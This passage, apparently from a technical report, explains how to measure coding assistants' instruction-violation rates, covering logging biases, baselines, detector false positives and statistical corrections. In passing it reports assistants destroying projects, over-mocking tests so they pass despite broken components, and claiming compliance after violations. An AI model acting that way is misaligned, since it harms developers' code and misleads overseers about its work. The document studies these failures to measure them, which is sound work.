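Both datasets contain only sessions that developers chose to publish. These developers are early adopters of logging tools who work on public projects, so private company code is missing. They may write more careful instructions than most people and check the results more closely. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat's September release come from Entire's own repository, where developers build tools for coding assistants.

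The logs also under-represent failed sessions. SWE-chat receives a log only when the developer commits some work, so a session in which the developer discards everything leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues estimated the possible effect on their success scores, which average 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. There is no similar estimate for violations, but developers are likely to abandon a session in which the assistant destroys the project, so the count of 11 severe cases is probably too low.

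Sessions from the same repository also tend to resemble each other. Tang and colleagues found that the next session in a repository had a breakdown 51.9% of the time after a session with one, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The 20,574 sessions are therefore not independent. The cause could be a persistent fault in the project, a badly worded instruction or a developer who complains readily.

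A company that makes a coding assistant, or a team that keeps its own logs, can avoid some of these problems by including abandoned sessions and full records of tool calls. Tang and colleagues propose running their method continuously on live sessions. That would give an ongoing count of complaints, but a violation rate also requires checking turns in which the developer said nothing.

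## Choosing the baseline

A team that measures how often its assistant breaks instructions needs a baseline, meaning a second rate to compare with the first, and the right one depends on what the team wants to know. In an invented example, the assistant breaks instructions on 20% of opportunities. It would have done the wrong thing on 50% of the same occasions if nobody had written the rules, so the context file helps a great deal. The team's own developers break the rules on 10% of occasions, so the assistant breaks them twice as often as its human colleagues do. Last spring's version of the assistant broke them on 25%, so the latest update may have helped a little.

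### The same tasks with the rule withheld

Assistants often do what a rule requires without being told. If a context file requires type annotations on new Python functions and the assistant would always write them anyway, its compliance is perfect but the rule has no effect. To measure the effect, a team can delete that one rule, run the same tasks again and apply the same detector, which then counts actions that would have been violations if the rule had been in force.

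Suppose, as an illustration, that the assistant complies on 80% of opportunities with the rule and 50% without it. The gain is 30 percentage points. The largest gain available was 50 points, so the rule achieved 60% of the possible gain:

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A rule that cuts the violation rate from 50% to 20% achieves 60% of the possible gain in compliance, which is also the proportional fall in violations. Teams should report both the gain in percentage points and the share of the possible gain, because the share can mislead when the default is already good. A rule that raises compliance from 98% to 99% achieves half the possible gain but changes the outcome in only one case in a hundred.

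In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, quoting the disclosure rule in AGENTS.md raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 11 to 23 of 30 runs, a gain of 40 percentage points, or 63% of the possible gain. With so few runs, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 63 points. Quoting the rule on running checks did not raise GPT-5.5's compliance. The runs without the quoted rule only approximate a withheld rule, because the policy was still in the repository, though assistants rarely opened it.

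An artificial rule makes the comparison simpler. In McMillan's experiment, assistants never wrote the comment "// @tracked" without a rule asking for it, so the baseline was zero and the compliance rate equaled the increase due to the rule. The baseline is also close to zero for tools that assistants seldom choose unprompted. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that assistants used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are probably also the ones set up to use it, so the mention may not explain the whole difference.

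The assistant can also pick up a convention from existing code. In a project where every function already has type annotations, it may add them even when the rule requiring them is withheld. The resulting baseline applies only to that project, which is what a team needs when deciding whether to keep the rule. Testing each rule in a 30-rule file separately takes 30 extra sets of runs. Removing the whole file takes only one extra set, but it doesn't show which rules made the difference.

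### Rules that oppose the default

*Harness-IF* identifies rules that go against what assistants do unprompted and scores them as a separate group, instead of measuring a gain for each rule. Its researchers built a library of 642 rules, starting from instruction files and contributor guides in public GitHub projects, and wrote 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Each task has 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's messages. Twelve models attempted every task three times, producing 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts after the researchers excluded rules that never applied.

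To identify the defaults, the researchers ran tasks on nine models without the rule in question. They labelled a rule as matching the default, opposing it or neutral if at least five models agreed. They labelled 287 rules this way, 170 of them as opposing the default. For most of the other rules, they used labels from their earlier curation of the library, and they could not trace where a few labels came from. Only 44.1% of the verdicts on rules that oppose the default involve rules labelled by the nine-model test.

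| Model | Compliance, all rules | Compliance, rules opposing the default | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
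| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Every model complied less often with rules that oppose the default than with rules overall, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The gap between these rules and the rest is larger, because rules that oppose the default account for 52% of all verdicts and so lower the overall figure too. Calculated from the published averages, the violation rate was about 28% for rules that oppose the default and 16% for the rest.

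The direction of this result is well supported. The gap averaged 11.8 points when the researchers used only labels from the nine-model test, and 13.1 points when they used only verdicts that scripts alone decided. It also barely differed between models in the nine-model test and other models. The order of the models is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.5 on rules that oppose the default, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in overall compliance between any two models adjacent in the ranking.

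This report counts a model as compliant even if it would have followed the rule without being told, so the overall scores are valid compliance rates. They overstate compliance, as the researchers conclude, only if compliance means obeying because of the rule, but they do overstate the effect of the instructions. The lower scores for "opposing" rules don't measure that effect either, because as many as four of the nine models may have followed such a rule unprompted, and these rules may be harder for other reasons. Only a comparison of how often models follow the same rule with and without the instruction measures that effect.

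A comparison that ignores defaults can easily mislead. In the same data, models followed 79.1% of the rules in project files but only 54.5% of those in the user's messages. Every scored rule in the user's messages opposed the default, while the project files had a mixture, so the gap doesn't show that developers should put their rules in a file. A different mix of rules may also help explain why the violation rate for project files here, 20.9%, is well above OctoBench's 1% to 11%, although *Harness-IF* also chose tasks partly for their difficulty.

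### Requirements left unstated

A developer might also ask how much more often the assistant fails to meet a requirement when the instructions leave it out. For any single requirement, this is the same experiment as withholding a rule, but the two baselines cover different requirements. The withheld-rule baseline starts from rules that developers thought worth writing down, while this one starts from requirements that they expected the assistant to infer. Failures to infer them are not violations, but a high failure rate is a good reason to write more requirements down.

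In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 on 49 short Python problems. They wrote a full description of each problem and then removed some of its requirements. For example, one full description asked for the unique values in a list in ascending order, and the shortened version asked only for the unique values. The models saw the shortened version and one test of the remaining requirements. Hidden tests checked the removed requirements. Each model wrote five solutions per problem.

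| Requirement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed | GPT-4.1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 14 of 245 (5.7%) | 18 of 245 (7.3%) |
| First hidden | 99 of 231 (42.9%) | 100 of 227 (44.1%) |
| Second hidden | 58 of 201 (28.9%) | 69 of 199 (34.7%) |
| Third hidden | 10 of 65 (15.4%) | 14 of 65 (21.5%) |

The failure rate was about 43% for hidden requirements and 6% for stated ones, but this gap doesn't show how much stating a requirement helps, because the two kinds of requirement also differed in other ways. The stated requirement was the core of the task, and the models received the test that checked it. The hidden ones were extra conditions, some of which nobody could have guessed. For example, one problem asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case, with a hidden requirement to reverse the string if it contains no letters. The hidden rates also cover only solutions that had passed the stated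 test.

A fair comparison would give the same models the full description and run the same hidden tests. Haing and colleagues never did this. They confirmed that correct reference solutions pass all the tests, so the requirements are achievable, but that doesn't show how often the models would meet them if told about them. The evidence is also closer to 47 independent observations than to 231, because on more than 90% of the problems, either all of a model's solutions that passed the stated test met the hidden requirements or none did.

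An assistant's default behavior depends on the task. Two problems, one asking for a list of unique values and the other for prime factors, had a hidden requirement that the output be in ascending order. Every solution that passed the stated test for the list problem failed this requirement, while every solution to the prime factors problem met it, because the usual method of factoring a number produces the factors in ascending order. A team that measured the default on one problem and applied it to the other would misjudge the effect of an "ascending order" rule.

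### Human developers under the same rules

People break project rules too, so a manager deciding how closely to review an assistant's work might want to know whether it breaks them more often than the team's developers do. That requires applying the same detector to the assistant and the developers, under the same rules and on similar work.

The closest study covered so far is *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* It used the same checker and human confirmation for all commits, but confirmed too few violations to show a difference between agent-assisted commits and others.

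In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) applied one detector to far more commits, but they measured how often commits added mocks to tests, not whether agents followed instructions. Mocks are stand-ins that let a test run without a real component such as a database or payment service. They make tests faster and more predictable, but a test that relies on them may pass even though the real components don't work together. Hora and Robbes searched 1.25 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, for test changes that introduced names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check, 94 of 100 detected cases were correct.

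Agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for non-agents. Part of this gap may exist because agents work more in projects that use many mocks, so Hora and Robbes also compared the two groups within each project. In the 179 projects with the most agent activity, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for non-agents. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers call statistically significant but negligible.

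A mock breaks a rule only where a rule forbids it, so none of these figures is a violation rate. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, instructs agents in its context file to mock external services. Browser Use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, uses its context file to ban mocks in tests, except mocks of the language model. The researchers found five agent commits that added mocks in Browser Use, two of which seem to fall outside the exception. They don't report how many opportunities the agent had to break the ban, or a matching figure for the project's human developers. Comparing compliance would require counting both groups' opportunities and violations across many projects with such a ban.

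The comparison group may include commits made with an agent, because this study counts every commit without a visible trace of an agent as "other", and some developers remove the line that credits one. In a manual check, all 500 commits labelled as an agent's were correct, but the check didn't measure how many agent commits ended up in the other group. Those misclassified commits would tend to make agents and people look more alike than they are. Rules from a contributor guide that applies to everyone make a fairer test than those in a CLAUDE.md file, which developers may never have read and which may include rules meant only for assistants.

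Reviewers' reactions are an unreliable substitute for a detector, because reviewers may look less closely at agents' work than at human work. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, and that the interventions on agents' work included enforcing project conventions. The smaller share doesn't show that agents comply more often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. The paper also compares how often merged agent and human pull requests later need a fix, under the same conditions for both, and a compliance study could borrow that design.

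Matching agents' pull requests with similar ones from people also helps. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared the complexity of 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with that of 2,275 matched ones from people. A study of compliance should also include rejected pull requests, since reviewers may have rejected some for breaking a rule.

A human baseline can also reveal faulty detectors. Voria and colleagues ran their scripts only on assistants' commits, and more than a third of the instructions they checked came out as never followed. Running the same scripts on human commits made under the same version of the file would help explain why. If developers also fail a check every time, the likely cause is a faulty script or a rule the project has abandoned. If they usually pass, the failures are more likely the assistant's.

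### An earlier version or period

Teams most often compare this month's rate with last month's, or a new model's rate with the old model's. The figures are easy to get, but a change in the rate may have little to do with the model.

A change in the mix of tasks can change the overall rate even if the assistant behaves the same way. In an invented example, an assistant breaks instructions on 5% of opportunities in routine maintenance and 20% in new features. In March, maintenance accounts for 80% of opportunities, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. By September, maintenance accounts for only 40%, and the overall rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The team can correct for this by calculating a rate for each type of task and weighting the September rates by the March shares, which gives 8% again. This corrects only for differences the team has recorded. New users who write vaguer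 rules or object more readily can also change the rate, and the team may have no record of those differences. Changes in tasks or users could also explain the decline in breakdowns per message that Tang and colleagues found.

An assistant can look worse over time because its instruction file changes. Developers tend to add a rule after the assistant does something they dislike, and they have little reason to keep rules it would follow without being told. The file therefore fills with rules that oppose the assistant's default behavior. *Harness-IF* reports violation rates of about 28% for such rules and 16% for others. At those rates, increasing the share of opposing rules from half to three-quarters would raise the overall violation rate from 22% to 25% with no change in the model.

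A harness update changes the assistant as defined here, but not the model, so a team comparing two models has to keep the harness the same. When Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md in September 2026, the rules in projects with only that file began to apply in its sessions. Violations per session could have risen simply because there were more instructions to break.

The timing of a model change can also mislead. If a team changes models after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably look better whichever model it chooses, because such months are partly bad luck.

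The detector may be the largest source of false change. *Harness-IF* used GPT-5.2 to judge most of its verdicts, then had Claude Opus 4.7 re-judge 200 of them. Both judges reached a clear verdict on 116, and they agreed on only 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa was 0.163, not far above the 0 expected by chance. Changes in individual models' pass rates ranged from a 40-point drop to a 33-point rise. These changes rest on about ten verdicts per model, so they exaggerate the likely effect on a large sample. Even so, a team that replaces its judge between two measurements can't assume the figures are comparable.

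Teams can correct for this by rescoring the old logs with the current detector. Suppose the old detector found a violation rate of 10% in March and the new one finds 16% in September. If the new detector finds 15% in the March logs, the change of detector accounts for five of the six points. Teams therefore need to keep the full logs and the context files in force at the time, not just the scores. The old and new logs must also record the same things. If only the newer logs include the assistant's commands, the detector will find violations in them that it cannot find in the older ones.

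Re-scoring removes differences in the detector but not in the tasks the assistant is given. To keep the tasks constant, a team can run every new version of the assistant on the same set, with the same repositories and rules. Each task needs several runs. *Harness-IF* found that when the same model repeated a task, compliance varied by an average of 15.6 points between the best and worst of three runs, more than the 13.7 points separating the best and worst models overall. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but a single run of a few tasks would reveal little about an update's effect.

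A frozen set gradually stops resembling the team's current work, and if the tasks are public, later models may have trained on them. The maker may withdraw the old model, after which the team can re-score its saved runs but can't produce new ones. A new model may not run in the old harness, as McMillan found with Claude Opus 4.7. The team can use the frozen set to measure how the assistant performs on fixed work, and the re-scored logs to measure what users experienced. If the rate rises in the logs but not on the frozen tasks, the team should first check whether its users, tasks or instructions have changed. To measure an update's effect on current work, the team needs a control group that uses the old version at the same time.

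## How false positives distort the measured rate

A detector that is nearly always right can still produce a badly wrong violation rate. When assistants follow most of their instructions, compliant actions far outnumber violations, so even a small error rate on compliant actions can produce more false positives than there are real violations. A team can correct for this if it knows how often its detector errs, but it can only learn this by having people label a sample of cases.

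### Comparing verdicts with the truth

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 opportunities to follow or break an instruction and commits a violation in 2% of them. The detector finds 85% of the violations (its sensitivity) and also flags 3% of the compliant cases (its false-positive rate).

| Invented example | Violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 294 | 464 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,506 | 9,536 |
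| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector reports a violation rate of 4.64%, more than twice the true rate. If θ is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

observed rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

= 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0464

Of the 464 flagged cases, 170 are real violations and 294 are false positives, so precision is about 37%.

False positives also make improvements look smaller. If the team rewrites its context file and halves the true rate to 1%, the observed rate becomes 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.82%. The observed rate falls by only about 18% because the number of false positives hardly changes (it rises from 294 to 297). Even if the assistant never broke an instruction, the observed rate would be 3%.

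With this detector, missed violations and false positives cancel out when the true rate is 16.7%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. Most rates in context-file tests such as OctoBench are below it.

The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The detector gives the right verdict in 96.8% of cases, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right in 98%.

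### Precision when violations are rare

Other detectors of rare errors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for made-up references in papers. If 2% of references are made up, about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are correct. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of the made-up references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct.

Precision depends on how rare violations are and on the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate. In the invented example, raising sensitivity from 85% to 100% would raise precision only from 37% to 40%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 3% to 0.5% instead would raise precision to 78%. To reach 90% precision without changing the sensitivity, the team would need a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

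Destructive actions are probably much rarer than 2%, which makes them even harder to count automatically. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break a policy, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. If the classifier catches 90% of the real violations, the measured rate is 90% higher than the true rate.

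A second check on the flagged cases, like the one Tang and colleagues added to their search of session logs, raises precision but can't recover violations that the first check missed, so a team measuring the rate still has to estimate their number.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows s and f, it can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Rearranging the equation gives

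observed rate = f + θ × (s − f)

θ = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0464 − 0.03) ÷ (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.0164 ÷ 0.82 = 2%. After the change to the context file it is 0.0082 ÷ 0.82 = 1%, so the correction recovers the full 50% reduction. Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

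The formula's result is only as accurate as the error rates put into it, and when violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. The table shows how the result changes for the same observed rate of 4.64% if the team has the sensitivity right but the false-positive rate slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 3% (correct) | 2.0% |
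| 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | −0.5% |

An error in sensitivity does much less damage. Assuming 75% or 95% instead of 85% would give corrected rates of 2.3% and 1.8%.

The formula produces a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the assumed false-positive rate exceeds the observed rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this often happens in disease surveys. It can happen by chance alone. If the team estimates the false-positive rate from 100 compliant cases, about 18% of the time it will find five or more false positives, which makes the corrected rate negative. Rounding the result up to zero would suggest that the assistant broke no instructions, when the data are too weak to determine whether it did.

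A negative result can also mean that the error rates came from data unlike the team's own. If a detector flags violations more often than compliant cases, its false-positive rate can't exceed its overall flag rate. The best-scoring model in OctoBench failed only 0.8% of the checks drawn from AGENTS.md, so the judge's false-positive rate on those checks was probably no more than about 0.8%. The judge disagreed with human experts on nearly a fifth of a balanced sample, but using that figure as the false-positive rate for these checks would make the corrected violation rate negative.

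*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A second false positive would have made the corrected rate negative.

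The variance of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from. If p is the observed rate among n cases, and people have labelled m₀ compliant cases and m₁ violations to estimate the error rates, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

With 500 compliant cases and 50 violations labelled, the 95% interval in the invented example runs from 0.1% to 3.9%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate. With 5,000 compliant cases, the interval narrows to 1.2% to 2.8%. Running the detector on more unlabelled sessions would barely narrow it. These intervals rely on a normal approximation that can perform poorly with small samples, and Lee and colleagues adjust it by adding a few imaginary cases to each count.

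 *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* makes this criticism of the interval that Rogan and Gladen themselves proposed.

Published detectors are often tested on similarly little data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so its error rates are close to those in the invented example. But three errors in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate between about 1% and 9%. If the observed rate were 4.64%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

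### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the observed rate without estimating sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. People label a random sample of the cases, the detector judges the same sample, and the gap between the two rates shows how far off the detector is:

corrected rate = detector's rate on the unlabelled cases − (detector's rate − human rate on the labelled sample)

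In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 opportunities would contain about 20 violations. The detector would flag 17 of them and about 29 compliant cases, giving a rate of 4.6%, compared with 2.0% from human labels. Subtracting this 2.6-point gap from the detector's measured rate of 4.64% gives about 2.0%. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It works whatever errors the detector makes, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population.

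This plain version gives the detector's verdicts full weight, which can make the estimate worse if the detector is noisy. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of the detector's information:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (detector's rate on the unlabelled cases − detector's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is close to 0 for a useless detector and close to 1 for an excellent one with many unlabelled cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for each method. Applied to the invented example, with 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled opportunities, they give these margins around the true rate of 2%:

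| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.43 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±1.19 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±0.74 |

Two of the three corrections are less precise here than using the human labels alone. The best weight is about a third, which makes 1,000 human labels as precise as about 1,370 would be without the detector. If the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 3%, they would be as precise as about 2,400.

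Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than even the plain version. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the plain version, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The judges were poor and the true rates were near 50%, so the gap would be smaller for a good detector.

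Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because it works even when the share of violations differs between the labelled set and the team's sessions. It does so by estimating the detector's error rates separately on violations and compliant cases. Suppose a team collected its labelled set to study the detector's mistakes, and half the cases are violations. Plain prediction-powered inference would put the violation rate at 10.6% instead of 2%, because missed violations are much more common in the labelled set than in the team's sessions. A team with a random sample should therefore use PPI++, and one with a specially collected set should use Rogan-Gladen or reweight the cases.

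Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a way to predict whether a judge is worth using. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, m the number of human labels and N the total number of cases, the labels are worth

m ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The detector in the invented example has a ρ² of about 0.30, so it helps only a little. He also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, but that is far too few for rare violations. At a true rate of 2%, more than half of random samples of 30 would contain no violation.

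A judge's verdicts need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions with no real difference, using uncorrected verdicts. In one case, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually considered almost perfect agreement, produced a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the violation rate is below a limit, such as 3%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a limit on the observed rate, which in the example is 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.03 = 5.46%, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. With the same 1,000 labels, the lowered limit is about 4.4%, so the team's observed rate of 4.64% would not pass. The human labels alone would pass, since 20 violations in 1,000 is low enough to show a rate below 3%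 at the same confidence level. Feng and colleagues likewise find that their method beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough.

### Drawing the human-labelled sample

The flagged cases are the easiest to check. If people read all 464 in the invented example, they will find 170 violations and know the precision exactly, but they will learn nothing about the violations the detector missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients who test positive.

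The 30 missed violations are spread among 9,536 unflagged cases. A random sample of 500 unflagged cases would contain 1.6 of them on average, and each one found stands for about 19 in the full set. The estimate of sensitivity therefore depends heavily on luck:

| Missed violations found in 500 | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.9% |
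| 2 | 82% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 69% | 2.5% |

The sample would contain no missed violations about a fifth of the time. To estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the team needs about 50 known violations, or roughly 2,500 randomly chosen opportunities. The violation rate is easier to estimate. If people label all 464 flagged cases and 536 random unflagged ones, the margin of error is roughly half a percentage point either side, narrower than any in the earlier comparison for the same total of 1,000 labels.

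This is a simple form of stratified sampling, in which the team divides the cases into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Each labelled case must count in proportion to the number of cases it represents. Without these weights, the team would estimate a false-positive rate of 37% instead of 3% from the 464 flagged and 500 unflagged cases. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives a real example. Its sample of 3,000 translated passages deliberately included many high-risk ones, and 6.9% of the sample had major errors. After weighting, the estimate for the full collection was 2.9%. The labels came from a panel of language models, so the weighted figure may also need correcting.

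A team can also stratify the unflagged cases by how suspicious they look, using signs such as pushback or a second detector's verdict. Suppose 500 of the unflagged cases look suspicious and contain 20 of the 30 missed violations. Labelling 250 of them would turn up about ten violations. The ten missed violations outside the suspicious group are spread among 9,036 ordinary cases. If the team labels 250 of those, each violation it finds would count as about 36 in the estimate. Stratifying helps only to the extent that the suspicious group contains the missed violations, and the team still has to sample the rest.

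*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal sampling saves the most work when the judge is much more reliable in some groups than in others, and when the reliable group is large. For example, people could label fewer cases for rules that a well-tested script checks and more for rules that a language model has to interpret.

The team can also estimate sensitivity by seeding the records with known violations and counting how many the detector finds. It can create a violation by editing a compliant session, for instance by removing a test run that an instruction required. It can also run the assistant without an instruction, have people identify actions that would have broken it, and restore the instruction to the record before the detector reads it. Fifty seeded violations would estimate sensitivity as precisely as 2,500 random records.

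Seeded violations may be easier to detect than real ones. People tend to plant obvious violations, and an edited record may contain inconsistencies that reveal the edit. An assistant that never received the instruction also won't claim to have followed it, as it might after a real violation. If the detector finds 95% of seeded violations but only 85% of real ones, using the seeded figure lowers the Rogan-Gladen estimate in the example from 2.0% to 1.8%. That error is small, but seeding doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which affects the estimate much more.

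Whichever method the team uses, it should not adjust the detector on the cases it uses to measure errors. Arawjo warns that even tweaking the judge's prompt after reading the disagreements makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The sample should also cover many sessions, because violations cluster within sessions, and the confidence intervals should account for that clustering. The study of AI reviewers handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers rather than individual pairs of comments.

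### When labellers disagree

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and require labellers either to agree or to settle disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. When violations are rare, small labelling errors matter as much as the detector's errors. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of compliant cases as violations, a true rate of 2% becomes about 3% in the labelled sample, and no correction based on that sample will remove the error.

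Overall agreement can hide serious disagreement about violations. In an invented example, two people label the same 1,000 opportunities and each marks 20 violations, but only 12 are marked by both. They agree on 98.4% of the opportunities, yet the violation rate is 1.2% if both must agree and 2.8% if either is enough. Cohen's kappa, at 0.59, reflects this disagreement better. The most useful figures to report are the number of violations both people marked and the number only one did.

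A third person can settle disputed cases using written rules on scope, exceptions and conflicting instructions. Labellers need the full session record and the context file as it stood at the time. They should not see the detector's verdict, which could sway them. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorted reports of AI security incidents into categories, people recorded their own judgment before seeing the classifier's. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the experts' sheets also left out which model had produced each answer.

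Some disputes will remain because the instruction is unclear. If one reader thinks "keep changes minimal" forbids renaming a variable and another doesn't, a majority vote produces a label but doesn't show what the developer meant. The team can ask the developer or, if that isn't possible, report the violation rate with and without the disputed cases.

### When the assistant or the detector changes

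A detector's error rates depend on what it checks. In the analysis of security incidents, the classifier's precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. Voria and colleagues found that only 71.3% of the instruction-checking scripts they audited implemented their rule correctly, so some rules will produce many more false positives than others. Changing the mix of rules can therefore change the overall error rates even if the detector stays the same.

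A new version of the assistant can also change the detector's error rates. Suppose the new version in the invented example halves the true violation rate to 1%, but writes longer explanations that raise the detector's false-positive rate from 3% to 4%. The observed rate rises from 4.64% to 4.81%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 2.2%, so the team would conclude that the violation rate had risen slightly when it had halved. The same mistake can happen in an A/B test if the detector's error rates differ between the groups.

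Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this distortion with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers but did better on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, so separate labels don't fully correct a comparison when the judge is this poor.

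A shared correction can also mislead when the judge's error rates seem similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge marked them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A team comparing two versions of an assistant should therefore have people label a fresh random sample from each, and report the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each version, with intervals.

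A change of detector takes less work to handle because the human labels remain valid. The team can run the new detector on the same labelled cases and recalculate its error rates, as long as nobody used those cases to tune it. Rewriting a judge's prompt or moving to a new version of its underlying model counts as a change of detector.

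## Fewer violations against more false alarms

When a detector can interrupt the assistant during a session, a false positive causes a false alarm, which is a block, warning or question about an action that broke no instruction. A team can correct a count for false positives afterwards, but it can't recover the time lost to false alarms. A team that wants to prevent violations therefore has to weigh the damage it avoids against the work it interrupts.

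Checks that prevent violations also make the violation rate harder to interpret. If a check blocks a forced push, the rate falls even though the assistant is no more obedient than before. Teams should record blocked attempts separately from completed violations, so they can tell whether a lower rate is due to the assistant or the check.

### Reminders, checks, questions and blocks

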